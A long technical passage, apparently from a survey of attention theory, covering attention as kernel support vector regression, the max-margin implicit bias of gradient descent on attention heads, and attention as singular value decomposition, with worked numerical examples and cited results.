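Because c_j/h(k_j) = v_j, the weight matrix simplifies to W = Σ_j v_j Φ(k_j)ᵀ. This is the transpose of the sum that linear attention stores in place of the individual keys. Linear attention therefore computes the primal form of the regression, while softmax attention, whose W would have infinitely many columns, computes the dual form. Nguyen and colleagues describe the primal form as an ordinary neural network layer with weights W, input Φ(x) and normalization h(x). Unlike the weights of an ordinary layer, which are fixed after training, this W changes with every sequence.

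Other choices of features and data points give other types of attention:

| Type | Feature map | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Infinite map of the exponential kernel | All keys |
| Linear | A finite map with positive scores | All keys |
| Sparse | As for softmax | A different subset of the keys for each query |
| Multi-head | As for softmax, with separate keys for each head | One data set per head, with a learned matrix combining the predictions |

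A typical finite map for linear attention adds 1 to each positive entry of the vector and exponentiates every other entry. For sparse attention, h must sum over the same subset as the output, or the weights would not sum to 1.

The derivation can also produce new designs if one changes the layer or the data and solves again. Nguyen and colleagues obtained two variants this way, Attention-BN and Attention-SH. The section "Whether better benchmark scores support an account" examines their gains over softmax.

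### What the derivation drops

If the bias b is free, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero forces the coefficients to sum to zero, so the values must satisfy Σ_j h(k_j) v_j = 0. Fixing b at zero removes this condition. Teo and Nguyen's derivation from kernel principal component analysis imposes the same condition, which the example head violates with a sum of −51.9.

Nguyen and colleagues also relax the bound on the coefficients. In the regression, each entry of v_j must lie between −C/h(k_j) and C/h(k_j). A transformer computes v_j = W_V x_j without this limit. With C = 10, the limits in the example would be ±0.90, ±2.12 and ±0.16, so the values 1 and −1 would both be out of range. The limit is tightest for the longest key, because that key has the largest row total.

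For a single sequence, relaxing the bound matters little, since any finite values satisfy it once C is large enough, and C = 63 is enough in the example. But C then no longer balances flatness against error, and with no upper limit on C the regression must fit every target to within ε.

Attention also lacks the sparsity of support vector regression, which usually has compact solutions because many points get a coefficient of exactly zero. The coefficients in attention are the entries of W_V x_j, which are almost never exactly zero, so practically every key in a head is a support vector.

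A fuller version of the derivation uses the tokens as data points and adds the residual connection, giving f(x) = W Φ(W_proj x)/h(x) + x + b. Nguyen and colleagues solve only for W and learn the projection W_proj by gradient descent. The regression applies W_proj to both the data points and the test point, but to match a transformer, they replace it with W_K for the data points and W_Q for the test point. The resulting formula solves the stated problem only if the two matrices are equal.

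### The missing targets

A regression needs targets, and a transformer has none for its attention heads. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) object in *Primal-Attention* that these targets are "practically non-existent", which makes the regression hard to use in optimization. They also object that the derivation relies on methods for symmetric kernels. Their alternative, covered in "Attention as singular value decomposition", does not use targets.

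Nguyen and colleagues write that the value vectors approximate the dual variables and are learned in training. On this view, W_V is a learned matrix that maps each token directly to its coefficient. They do not claim that a transformer solves the regression, and they leave it to future work to build more of the dual solution's structure into the values.

Causal masks make the objection stronger, because each position then has its own regression on the keys up to that point. In the example, the prediction at key 1 is 1 in the regression for token 1, 0.73 in the regression for token 2 and −0.42 in the regression for token 3. If each regression fits its targets exactly, key 1 needs three different targets.

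This happens in general because adding a key leaves a weighted average unchanged only if the new value equals the old average. A single target per key would therefore suffice only if all the values were the same.

The dual form applies more literally to a linear layer trained by gradient descent, where the targets do exist. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) starts from the fact that such a layer is equivalent to a memory of all its training examples. Each training step adds the product of an error signal and the input to the weights. The layer's output is therefore its initial response plus a sum of these error signals, each weighted by the dot product of its training input with the new input. This is attention without the softmax, and the dual coefficients are the error signals from training.

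### Any set of values solves some regression

The theorem holds for any keys and any values, so it implies nothing specific to trained transformers. Each row of the head's weight matrix W = Σ_j v_j Φ(k_j)ᵀ is a linear combination of the keys' feature vectors. If another matrix gives the same outputs at every key, its difference from W gives zero at every key, so the rows of the difference are orthogonal to the keys' feature vectors and therefore to the rows of W. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the other matrix is the squared length of W plus that of the difference, so W is the smallest matrix that reproduces the head's own outputs at the keys.

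Such a minimum-norm fit is a support vector regression with ε = 0 and no limit on the coefficients. Its targets are the head's own outputs, which are −0.42, 0 and −0.75 in the example. If the values were 5, −2 and 7 instead, the head would be the minimum-norm fit to 5.70, 1.39 and 6.62.

The conclusion also holds for a positive tolerance ε if each target is shifted by ε in the direction of its value's sign. With ε = 0.1, the regression returns the values 1, 0 and −1 for the targets −0.32, 0 and −0.85.

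If the keys are all different, the values are also the regression's only solution. Hofmann and colleagues call a kernel strictly positive definite if, for distinct points, Σ c_i c_j K_ij is zero only when every c_i is zero. *A Fock space approach to the theory of strictly positive kernels* (2022) proves that exp(t x·y) has this property for every t > 0, including t = 1/√D.

If the sum were zero for some coefficients, then Σ_j c_j exp(t k_j·x) would be zero for every x. There is a direction in which the distinct keys all have different dot products. As x moves far along it, the term with the largest dot product outgrows all the others, so its coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument shows that the remaining coefficients are also zero, one at a time.

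Different sets of values therefore always give different outputs at the keys, and any set of outputs can be produced by some set of values. This is not true of every kernel. Under the squared dot product, the feature vector of the key (2,0) is four times that of the key (1,0), so the values 1, 0, −1 and the values 5, 0, −2 give identical outputs for every query. A head with this kernel is still a minimum-norm fit, but its outputs do not determine its values.

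Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, give a parallel derivation from Gaussian process regression, which uses squared error instead of the tolerance and assumes noise of variance σ² in the targets. For targets Z and a Gram matrix K, its predictions at the data points are K(K + σ²I)⁻¹Z. Setting Z = (K + σ²I)V makes these predictions KV, which is attention without the softmax's division by row totals. Because Z is defined from V, the match holds for any V.

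That derivation needs W_Q = W_K, an assumption that *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) also makes. Bui and colleagues avoid it by treating queries and keys as inputs to two correlated processes. Unlike the attention formula, the regression estimates the uncertainty of each output. Its variance, K − K(K + σ²I)⁻¹K, contains neither Z nor V, so constructing the targets afterward does not affect it.

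The account makes a prediction only if the targets come from somewhere other than the head's outputs. Suppose the head should reproduce the labels 1, 0 and −1 at the three keys. A kernel smoother uses these labels as the values and returns −0.42, 0 and −0.75. The regression instead solves for the values that return the labels exactly, which are 13.4, −3.9 and −2.9. In-context learning allows this comparison because the examples in a prompt come with labels.

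A single layer alone could not produce the regression's values, because each value depends on all the keys and labels, whereas W_V x_j depends only on the vector of token j. In the first layer, that vector contains only the token and its position. In later layers it can contain information about the rest of the prompt, so a trained model could in principle have values that solve a regression on the labels. However, the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find them.

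## Training as a search for the maximum margin between tokens

The regression account takes a head's weights as given, but another account starts from the training that produces them. It builds on a known result that gradient descent on simple classifiers settles on a particular solution even when many fit the data equally well.

### Gradient descent on separable data

Logistic regression classifies a point x by the sign of w·x. With labels y of 1 or −1, training minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) over the training points. If some w classifies every point correctly, the data are separable and no w minimizes the loss, because doubling the length of such a w always lowers it. Gradient descent therefore lengthens w without limit, but the direction of w converges.

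The limiting direction is the direction of the shortest w that satisfies y w·x ≥ 1 for every training point. This w solves the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) problem, and the boundary it defines lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. The points with y w·x = 1 are the support vectors. Soudry and colleagues proved this theorem in 2018, and *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) states it. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024) point out in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* that the theorem holds for any starting weights.

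The exponential in the loss explains the result. A point with margin m = y w·x contributes to each update in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is about e^(−m) when m is large. Suppose two points have margins of 1 and 2 per unit length of w. When w has length 1, their contributions are 0.27 and 0.12. When w has length 10, the nearer point contributes about 22,000 times as much. Eventually almost all of each update comes from the nearest points, so w approaches a combination of them, as in the SVM solution.

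### The same problem for attention

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, found a similar effect in a one-layer model that classifies sequences. A query token z attends to the tokens x_1, …, x_T, and a fixed vector v, the linear head, turns the result into a prediction:

f = v·Σ_t a_t x_t, where a_t is the softmax of x_tᵀWz over the tokens.

The matrix W = W_KᵀW_Q combines the key and query matrices and absorbs the 1/√D scaling. For a sequence with label Y = ±1, the token score γ_t = Y v·x_t measures how much the token x_t helps the prediction. It is separate from the query–key score x_tᵀWz inside the softmax. The optimal token is the one with the highest token score.

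Training lowers the loss by raising Y f = Σ_t a_t γ_t, a weighted average of the token scores γ_t. This average is largest when the optimal token has all the weight, so with a linear head, training favors selecting a single token. The softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly 1 when W is finite, so W grows without limit, as w does in logistic regression.

The weight on each of the other tokens shrinks exponentially as its query–key score falls further below the optimal token's. The tokens with the smallest gaps come to dominate the updates, as the nearest points do in logistic regression. The exponential comes from the softmax, so the loss does not need to contain one. The earlier paper *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that the max-margin result holds even with the linear loss −Y f.

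The corresponding SVM finds the W with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) such that

(x_i,opt − x_i,t)ᵀ W z_i ≥ 1

for every training sequence i and every token t other than the optimal one.

For example, suppose the tokens are (1,0) and (0,1), with (1,0) optimal, and the query is (1,0). The difference between the tokens is (1,−1), so the only constraint is W_11 − W_21 ≥ 1. The smallest solution has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The tokens' query–key scores are then 0.5 and −0.5, so the optimal token gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. Multiplying W by 5 raises the score difference to 5 and the weight to 0.99.

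Gradient descent finds this direction slowly. Let v = (1,0), Y = 1, the loss be −Y f and the step size be 1. Every update is then a positive multiple of the SVM solution. Suppose W starts with rows (0,1) and (0,0), which gives the two tokens equal scores and is at 90 degrees to the SVM solution. This starting part stays fixed while the rest of W grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The angle is about 10.5 degrees after 1,000 steps and still about 5.6 degrees after a million. The optimal token's weight exceeds 0.999 after 1,000 steps, so the head selects its token long before W reaches the maximum-margin direction.

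### What the theorems guarantee

The SVM has a solution only if some W satisfies all its constraints. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that such a W exists for almost all datasets if the token dimension d is at least max(T − 1, n), where n is the number of training sequences. When d ≥ T − 1, the T − 1 token differences within a sequence are usually linearly independent, so some vector has a dot product of 1 with each of them. When d ≥ n, the queries are usually linearly independent too, so one matrix can map each sequence's query to that sequence's vector.

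The argument holds whichever tokens are optimal. In large dimensions, attention can therefore select any token from each sequence, and only the token scores determine which choice lowers the loss.

The first theorems on direction concern the regularization path, which is the best W of norm at most R as R grows. If the optimal tokens are unique and the SVM has a solution, the path converges in direction to that solution. With separately trained matrices W_K and W_Q, the path instead minimizes the nuclear norm of W (the sum of its singular values), because this norm equals the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared entries in two matrices whose product is W.

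The two norms can lead to different selections. Suppose the query (1,0) must prefer the token (1,1) to both (0,1) and (1,0), and the query (0,1) must prefer (1,1) to (0,1). With a margin of 1, these constraints require W_11, W_21 and W_12 to be at least 1 and leave W_22 free. Minimizing the Frobenius norm sets W_22 = 0. Minimizing the nuclear norm sets W_22 = 1, which makes the two rows identical and reduces the rank to 1. The query (0,1) then also prefers (1,1) to (1,0), a comparison that training never included for this query.

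Every solution has rank at most n under either norm, because any part of W that acts on directions outside the span of the n queries increases the norm without helping to satisfy a constraint. Tarzanagh and colleagues use this to justify giving query and key vectors fewer dimensions than the token vectors when data are limited.

The nuclear-norm result matched their experiments, but they did not prove it for gradient descent itself. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) reports that Sheen and colleagues later showed that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, minimizes the nuclear norm.

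### When gradient descent selects the wrong token

Gradient descent has one limiting direction in logistic regression but can have several in attention. Consider three tokens, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0.5), in a head whose query–key score is w times the first coordinate and whose token score is the second coordinate. The first token is optimal, and the head selects it as w goes to minus infinity. With the loss −Y f, gradient descent sends w to minus infinity if w starts below about 1.0. If w starts higher, it goes to plus infinity and the head selects the third token, whose token score is only 0.5.

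At w = 1 the optimal token has 9% of the weight and the third token has 67%. Taking weight from the middle token, which has a token score of 0, improves the prediction more than moving weight back to the first token would. Tarzanagh and colleagues call a selection locally optimal if each selected token has a higher token score than its support tokens, which are the tokens whose attention scores are exactly 1 below its own in the SVM solution. They prove that gradient descent converges to the direction of the SVM solution for such a selection if it starts close enough to that direction with large enough parameters.

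Convergence to the globally optimal direction needs stronger conditions. The earlier paper proved it for a single training sequence in which all non-optimal tokens have the same token score. For several sequences, Tarzanagh and colleagues require the first gradient step to separate the optimal tokens from the rest and all later steps to keep them separated by a fixed margin.

They conjecture that a larger dimension removes the bad directions. To test this, they trained W on 500 random problems per dimension, each with five sequences of five tokens. The share of runs that reached the globally optimal direction approached 100% as the dimension grew. When the optimal tokens had only a small margin or could not be separated, gradient descent tended to find other tokens with a larger margin. A head may therefore favor easily separated tokens over more informative ones. The tokens in these tests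 were random vectors, however, and a language model's tokens have much more structure.

### Heads that combine several tokens

Trained attention heads often spread weight over several tokens. This can be the best choice when a nonlinear head, such as a transformer's feed-forward block, follows attention.

Suppose the head computes v·x − λ|x|² from the attention output x, the label is 1, and the tokens are orthogonal unit vectors. The squared length of the output is the sum of the squared attention weights, so the penalty is smallest when the weight is spread evenly. With token scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the best weights are 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Sparsemax assigns the same weights to these scores because it solves the same optimization problem.

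A softmax can approach these weights only if W has two parts. Tarzanagh and colleagues propose

W ≈ W_fin + R·W_dir,

where R grows without limit. The directional part W_dir acts as a mask. It gives the selected tokens equal query–key scores and separates them from the others by the maximum margin. The finite part W_fin sets the proportions among the selected tokens. In the example, it must give the first token a lead of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 over the second. If the directional part puts the third token 10 below the second, the third token's weight is about 0.00002.

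They tested the formula on a small nonlinear head with random sequences. It matched the trained W closely, with an average correlation above 0.99 in the higher dimensions, while an SVM that selects one token per sequence fitted poorly. They took the selected tokens and their proportions from the trained head and chose R to maximize the correlation, so the test checks the form of W, not which tokens training selects. They also excluded runs in which any attention weight fell between 0.000001 and 0.001, so the results cover only heads that clearly select or ignore each token. In a related experiment, the match weakened as the head selected more tokens.

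### Next-token prediction

Language models predict tokens rather than labels, and the same context can have several continuations. In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) represent this with a graph for each possible last token. For every training sequence that ends in that token, they draw an arrow from the correct next token to each other token in the sequence. If arrows lead from token a to token b but not back, a has priority. If they lead both ways, the two have equal priority.

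Suppose three training sequences each contain a, b and c and end in c, and the next token is a in two of them and b in the third. Arrows connect a and b in both directions, and each has priority over c. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent then drives c's weight toward 0 and keeps the score gap between a and b finite. Here a gets 2/3 of the weight and b gets 1/3, so the gap is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The result has the same two-part form as the formula for nonlinear heads.

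With a logarithmic loss, the training problem is convex in W under the paper's assumptions, so gradient descent converges from any starting point. These assumptions are demanding, because the correct next token must already appear in the input, and each token's vector in the fixed output layer must match that token's input vector and have a dot product of 0 with all the others. The second condition is impossible to meet if the vocabulary is larger than the dimension of the vectors, and language models typically have vocabularies many times larger.

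*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) extends the idea to finding an earlier match for the current token and copying what followed it, which is closer to what trained models do. The model trains with squared error, which has no exponential tail. In a minimal version, under explicit assumptions, the weights still grow as the logarithm of training time and align with a maximum-margin solution, and attention comes to select only the true match.

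### Convergence rates, optimizers and trainable heads

The original theorems describe only the limit of infinite training. Later work added convergence rates, which depend heavily on the optimizer. Normalized gradient descent divides each gradient by its length, so its steps do not shrink as the loss flattens. Mirror descent generalizes gradient descent by allowing other measures of distance. The table leaves out constants and uses t for the number of steps.

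| Work | Method | Distance from the maximum-margin direction | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudeva and colleagues | Normalized gradient descent, fixed head | t^(−3/4) | Nearly orthogonal tokens, equal token scores for non-optimal tokens |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | Normalized gradient descent with shrinking steps, trained head | 1/log t, down to a small tolerance | Random Gaussian tokens, large dimension |
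| Julistiono and colleagues | Ordinary gradient descent, fixed head | Squared distance of (log log t)²/log t | Start close to a locally optimal direction |

At a million steps, t^(−3/4) is about 0.00003 and 1/log t is about 0.07. Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, and found that normalized steps trained it much faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent and nearly as fast as Adam. On image datasets, normalized steps were slower. They checked the direction of W only on synthetic data.

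Julistiono and colleagues generalized the SVM by replacing the sum of squared entries in W with a sum of p-th powers. For p close to 1, the solution tends to have fewer large entries. They trained transformers with three, four or six layers to classify movie reviews, and p = 1.1 gave accuracies of 83.4% to 83.7%, against 81.1% to 82.2% for gradient descent. Training with p = 1.1 also left 18,206 entries of at least 0.06 in the key matrices, compared with 27,224 for gradient descent. The evidence that it selects tokens better is weaker, because it consists of attention maps for five short sentences, and the p = 1.1 model focused more on the decisive word in three of them.

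Language models are usually trained with Adam or a related method, which favors a different margin from plain gradient descent. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that Adam's bias also depends on how the learning rate changes during training, so a theorem for gradient descent with a constant learning rate may not identify the right SVM.

A fixed output head determines the token scores in advance, but in practice the head and token vectors train together with attention. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a classifier that learns its token vectors. The first gradient step moves each token's vector along the output vector v in proportion to how much more often the token appears in positive examples than in negative ones. Training the query then makes attention select every token that reveals the label. If the query's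 direction converges, its limit is the maximum-margin direction for some selection that includes all of those tokens.

The proof assumes that each sequence has exactly one informative token and that the dimension is very large. Even for two sequences of two tokens, the bound requires more than 10^44 dimensions. Such bounds are usually much larger than necessary, and the experiments suggest that this one is too. On film and restaurant reviews, small models with one or two layers gave more attention to tokens that were more strongly associated with a label. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters in these models, whereas in the theoretical analysis they held the head fixed and trained the token vectors for only one step.

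*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) also trains the query–key scores and the values together. The attention weights concentrate on a few tokens even when more uniform weights would give the same predictions. The paper links this to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large weights in trained transformers regardless of their content. If this link is right, a head's concentration on a token doesn't prove that the token is informative.

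### How far the theory is from language models

The theorems about gradient descent mostly concern one attention layer with one head. In a deep model, the vectors that a head compares come from earlier layers, which are also being trained, so the token scores and the points that the SVM has to separate change during training. Tarzanagh and colleagues suggest viewing a deep transformer as a hierarchy of SVMs, but leave the extension to several layers and heads as an open problem.

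Language models also train on far more text than the dimension condition covers. With 512-dimensional token vectors, the condition holds for up to 512 training sequences of up to 513 tokens each. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an SVM might still have a solution with more data, but the theorem no longer guarantees one. Real text also gives conflicting evidence about which token to select, and the finite part of W then matters as much as the margin.

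Practical training stops after a finite number of steps, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, keeps W from growing without limit. The two-token example shows that a head can put almost all its attention on the selected token while W is still well away from its limiting direction, so concentrated attention in a trained model is compatible with the theory but does not confirm it.

The closest test on large language models is indirect. *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) defines a topic as a set of Li and colleagues' priority graphs. For a one-layer model trained on two topics, the paper proves that a prompt on one topic can trigger a switch only if some lower-priority token appears more often than all the higher-priority ones. Longer prompts make a switch less likely, and more ambiguous prompts do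 not make it more likely.

In the experiments with current language models, neither longer nor more ambiguous prompts made topic changes appreciably more likely. This agrees with the theory, but a model that simply learned from coherent text to stay on topic would behave the same way. Comparing the models' query and key matrices with an SVM solution would be a more direct test, but the experiments did not include this comparison.

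## Attention as singular value decomposition

The regression account needs a target output for every key, which a transformer does not have. Chen and colleagues avoid this by starting from singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs only a matrix. SVD also treats rows and columns separately, so it still applies when W_Q and W_K differ.

### The decomposition of the example matrix

SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a strength σ, a vector u with one entry per row and a vector z with one entry per column, and its entry in row i and column j is σu_i z_j. All the vectors have length 1. The u vectors of different patterns are orthogonal, and so are the z vectors. The strengths are the singular values, and the u and z vectors are the left and right singular vectors. For an attention matrix A, each row belongs to a query and each column to a key:

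A = σ_1 u_1 z_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 z_2ᵀ + …

The attention matrix of the three-token example has three patterns.

| Pattern | Singular value | Share of squared total | Left vector (queries 1, 2, 3) | Right vector (keys 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.039 | 74.8% | 0.47, 0.61, 0.64 | 0.39, 0.79, 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.602 | 25.1% | 0.87, −0.20, −0.44 | 0.10, −0.55, 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.1% | 0.14, −0.76, 0.63 | 0.92, −0.27, −0.29 |

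The first two patterns account for 99.9% of the sum of the squared singular values, and dropping the third changes no attention weight by more than about 0.02. The second pattern increases query 1's weight on key 3 and decreases its weight on key 2, and does the opposite for query 3.

The largest singular value of an attention matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a column of values. Each row sums to 1, so a column of ones produces a column of ones, and the largest singular value is therefore always at least 1.

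The softmax can also add patterns. In the example, each query and key has two entries, so the table of scores, with rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, −2), has only two nonzero singular values. The softmax adds a third. With 64-dimensional keys, the scores have at most 64 nonzero singular values, but the attention matrix can have as many as there are tokens.

### Lanczos's equations and Suykens's optimization problem

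In 1958 Lanczos characterized the decomposition by a pair of equations:

A z_k = σ_k u_k and Aᵀ u_k = σ_k z_k.

Multiplying a right singular vector by A gives a multiple of the corresponding left singular vector, and multiplying that left vector by the transpose of A gives a multiple of the right one. In the example, A z_1 is (0.48, 0.64, 0.66), which is 1.039 times u_1.

Suykens (2024), in *New Synergies Between Deep Learning and Kernel Machines*, derives the same equations from an optimization problem that he introduced in *SVD revisited* (2015). It has two sets of data points, x_i for the rows and y_j for the columns, with a feature map for each, φ and ψ. The problem is to minimize

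−w_e·w_r + (γ/2) Σ_i e_i² + (γ/2) Σ_j r_j²

subject to e_i = w_e·φ(x_i) and r_j = w_r·ψ(y_j). The numbers e_i and r_j are the projections of the two sets of features onto the weight vectors w_e and w_r.

As in support vector regression, one attaches a multiplier to each constraint, α_i for the rows and β_j for the columns, and sets the derivatives to zero:

- From w_e: w_r = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i).
- From w_r: w_e = Σ_j β_j ψ(y_j).
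- From e_i and r_j: e_i = α_i/γ and r_j = β_j/γ.

Each weight vector is thus a combination of the other side's features. Let K_ij = φ(x_i)·ψ(y_j). Substituting the weights into the constraints gives Kβ = α/γ and Kᵀα = β/γ, which are Lanczos's equations with a singular value of 1/γ.

Whether the objective has a minimum depends on γ. Suppose there is one row and one column, each with the feature 1, so that K and its singular value are both 1. If γ = 1, the objective is ½(w_e − w_r)², and every pair of equal weights minimizes it. If γ = 2, only zero weights minimize it. If γ = 0.5, setting both weights to c gives −c²/2, which decreases without limit as c grows.

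In *Learning in Feature Spaces via Coupled Covariances*, Tao, Tonin and colleagues (2024) raise this as a general problem, since the objective is unbounded unless the constants match the singular values. They note that Suykens's version allows only finite-dimensional feature maps, which excludes the exponential kernel because its feature map is infinite-dimensional. They replace it with two linked equations, in which the covariance of the row features maps the column directions to multiples of the row directions, and the covariance of the column features does the reverse. This allows infinite-dimensional feature maps, and the solution is still the SVD of K.

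Kernel principal component analysis, by contrast, solves a separate problem for each set of features. Wesel and Batselier (2024), in *A Kernelizable Primal-Dual Formulation of the Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition*, point out that the method describes only one side of a data matrix and misses any asymmetry.

### From queries and keys to the attention output

Chen and colleagues apply Suykens's problem to attention. They use the tokens of one sequence as both sets of data points, with one feature map, φ_q, for queries and another, φ_k, for keys. The kernel matrix K_ij = φ_q(x_i)·φ_k(x_j) is then the attention matrix.

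Softmax attention fits this form if, for example, φ_k is the exponential kernel's feature map and φ_q is the same map divided by the query's row total. In fact, any matrix K fits, with row i as the feature vector of query i and a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere as the feature vector of key j. The account therefore places no restriction on the attention weights, and its claims about attention concern the values.

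Instead of one direction, Chen and colleagues use s directions at once, so w_e and w_r become matrices W_e and W_r with s columns. Leaving out a factor that depends on the sequence, their objective is

J = ½ Σ_i e_iᵀΛe_i + ½ Σ_j r_jᵀΛr_j − Tr(W_eᵀW_r),

where e_i = W_eᵀφ_q(x_i), r_j = W_rᵀφ_k(x_j), Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive constants and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. They describe the problem as maximizing the variance of both projections, with the last term as a regularizer that couples them.

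Chen and colleagues then attach a vector of multipliers h_ei to each query and h_rj to each key. The derivatives give

- W_r = Σ_i φ_q(x_i) h_eiᵀ and W_e = Σ_j φ_k(x_j) h_rjᵀ
- h_ei = Λe_i and h_rj = Λr_j

Let H_e and H_r be the matrices with these multipliers as rows, and let Σ, written without an index, be the inverse of Λ. Eliminating the weights gives the dual problem

K H_r = H_e Σ and Kᵀ H_e = H_r Σ.

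These are Lanczos's equations again, so the columns of H_e and H_r are left and right singular vectors of the attention matrix, and Σ contains its singular values.

J has no maximum, so the word "maximize" needs a qualification. With one row, one column and Λ = 1, for example, J is ½(w_e − w_r)², which can be arbitrarily large. The derivation uses only the points where the derivatives are zero, so it does not show that attention captures the most variance possible.

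Substituting W_e into e(x) = W_eᵀφ_q(x) gives the dual form of the projection,

e(x) = Σ_j κ(x, x_j) h_rj,

where κ(x, x_j) is the attention weight. This is the attention formula with h_rj in place of the value v_j. Chen and colleagues conclude that when the values equal these multipliers, they are the right singular vectors of the attention matrix.

### What this implies for the output columns

With V = H_r, the head's output is KV = H_e Σ. Each column of the output is then a left singular vector times its singular value. This has three consequences:

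- Any two output columns with different singular values are orthogonal.
- Each output column is as long as its value column times the singular value.
- If the attention matrix has only a few large singular values, most of the remaining output columns are close to zero.

In the example, the values z_1 give outputs of 0.48, 0.64 and 0.66, and the values z_2 give 0.53, −0.12 and −0.27. The dot product of these two output columns is zero up to rounding.

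The example's values, 1, 0 and −1, do not form a singular vector. Applying K and then Kᵀ to a right singular vector returns a multiple of that vector, but applying them to these values gives (−0.07, 0.07, −0.27). About 73% of the value column's squared length lies along z_3, the direction that the head shrinks to 3% of its length, so values of length 1.41 produce outputs of length only 0.45.

Nothing in ordinary attention enforces the condition. The values are W_V x_j with the same W_V for every sequence, while the singular vectors depend on all the attention weights of the sequence. With 64 value columns and 20 tokens, the columns can be orthogonal only if at least 44 of them are zero.

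A causal mask makes the condition even harder to meet. In the masked example, the first two tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (0.269, 0.731), and the first right singular vector is (0.95, 0.31). Adding the third token changes it to (0.78, 0.63, 0.04). The values of the first two tokens cannot change when the third is added, but no right singular vector of the longer matrix keeps the old ratio between the first two entries. A head with a causal mask can therefore meet the condition only approximately, at best. "Whether trained value vectors match the predictions" covers the measurements.

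### Primal-Attention

Chen and colleagues also used the derivation to design a new layer, Primal-Attention, which computes the projections directly from W_e and W_r without forming the attention matrix. Its computation therefore grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically.

The layer outputs both sets of projections. The dual form of the second set is r(x) = Σ_i κ(x_i, x) h_ei. This sum gives a token information from the tokens that attend to it, whereas ordinary attention gives it information from the tokens it attends to. The layer concatenates e and r, and a learned matrix maps the result to the usual output size.

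It replaces the softmax with cosine features, where φ_q(x) and φ_k(x) are the query and the key, each divided by its length. In the example, keys 1 and 3 point the same way, so they become identical, and the kernel matrix has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1), with singular values 2, 1 and 0. Long keys no longer get the extra weight that softmax gives them, and scores can be negative.

Primal-Attention adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a coefficient times the sum of J² over the layers that use it. Chen and colleagues prove that J is zero at every solution of the dual problem, so training can push J toward zero without computing an SVD. This is because J scales with the square of the weights once the constraints are substituted. Where all the derivatives are zero, scaling the weights slightly does not change J to first order, so J must be zero.

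The converse does not hold. In the case with one row and one column, Λ = 0.5 would correspond to a singular value of 2, which K does not have, yet J is zero at w_e = 1 and w_r = 3.73. Training also learns Λ, so a small penalty does not show that the layer has found singular vectors.

The layer also departs from the theory by making W_e a learned matrix that all sequences share, whereas the derivation computes it as a sum over the keys of one sequence. With these fixed weights alone, a token's output would depend only on that token. Chen and colleagues therefore usually multiply the weights by a matrix f(X) that contains a random sample of the sequence's tokens, typically up to ten times as many tokens as there are directions. In the causal version for next-word prediction and control tasks, running averages of the queries and keys also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.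 "Whether better benchmark scores support an account" compares the layer's results with softmax attention.

### Measured spectra of attention matrices

Part of the motivation for Primal-Attention was that attention matrices in trained models have few large singular values. Chen and colleagues measured this on the ImageNet-1K dataset in DeiT-Small/16, an image classifier with 12 attention layers that represents each image by 197 tokens. They plotted the share of variance that the largest singular values explain in several layers. The singular values fall off faster in deeper layers, so fewer patterns are enough to describe the matrices there.

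They then trained a version with Primal-Attention in the last layer. The singular values of its last attention matrix decayed faster than the ordinary model's, which they take as a sign of more informative features. The faster decay is partly a result of the design, because cosine features of 64 dimensions allow at most 64 nonzero singular values, whereas a softmax matrix for 197 tokens can have 197.

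Fast decay of the singular values does not favor the SVD account over the others, since every attention matrix has an SVD whatever the head computes. A head that spreads its weight evenly has the fastest decay possible. At β = 0, every entry of the example matrix is 1/3, and its singular values are 1, 0 and 0. Token vectors that grow more alike with depth would also make the singular values decay faster. "Whether tokens cluster in trained transformers" examines this possibility.

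### Singular vectors of the weight matrices

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network do, apply SVD to a different matrix, W_QᵀW_K. The score between tokens i and j, before scaling, is x_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_j, so this matrix determines which features of the tokens a head responds to. W_V and the output matrix determine what the head adds to each token's representation.

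| | Attention matrix | Query–key matrix W_QᵀW_K |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the input | Yes | No, fixed after training |
| Rows and columns | One per token | One per entry of a token vector |
| Most nonzero singular values | Number of tokens | Length of a query or key |
| Singular values in the example | 1.039, 0.602, 0.030 | 3.162, 1 |

Decomposing the query–key matrix splits each score into a sum of terms, one for each pair of singular vectors:

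x_iᵀ W_QᵀW_K x_j = Σ_k (x_i·u_k) σ_k (z_k·x_j).

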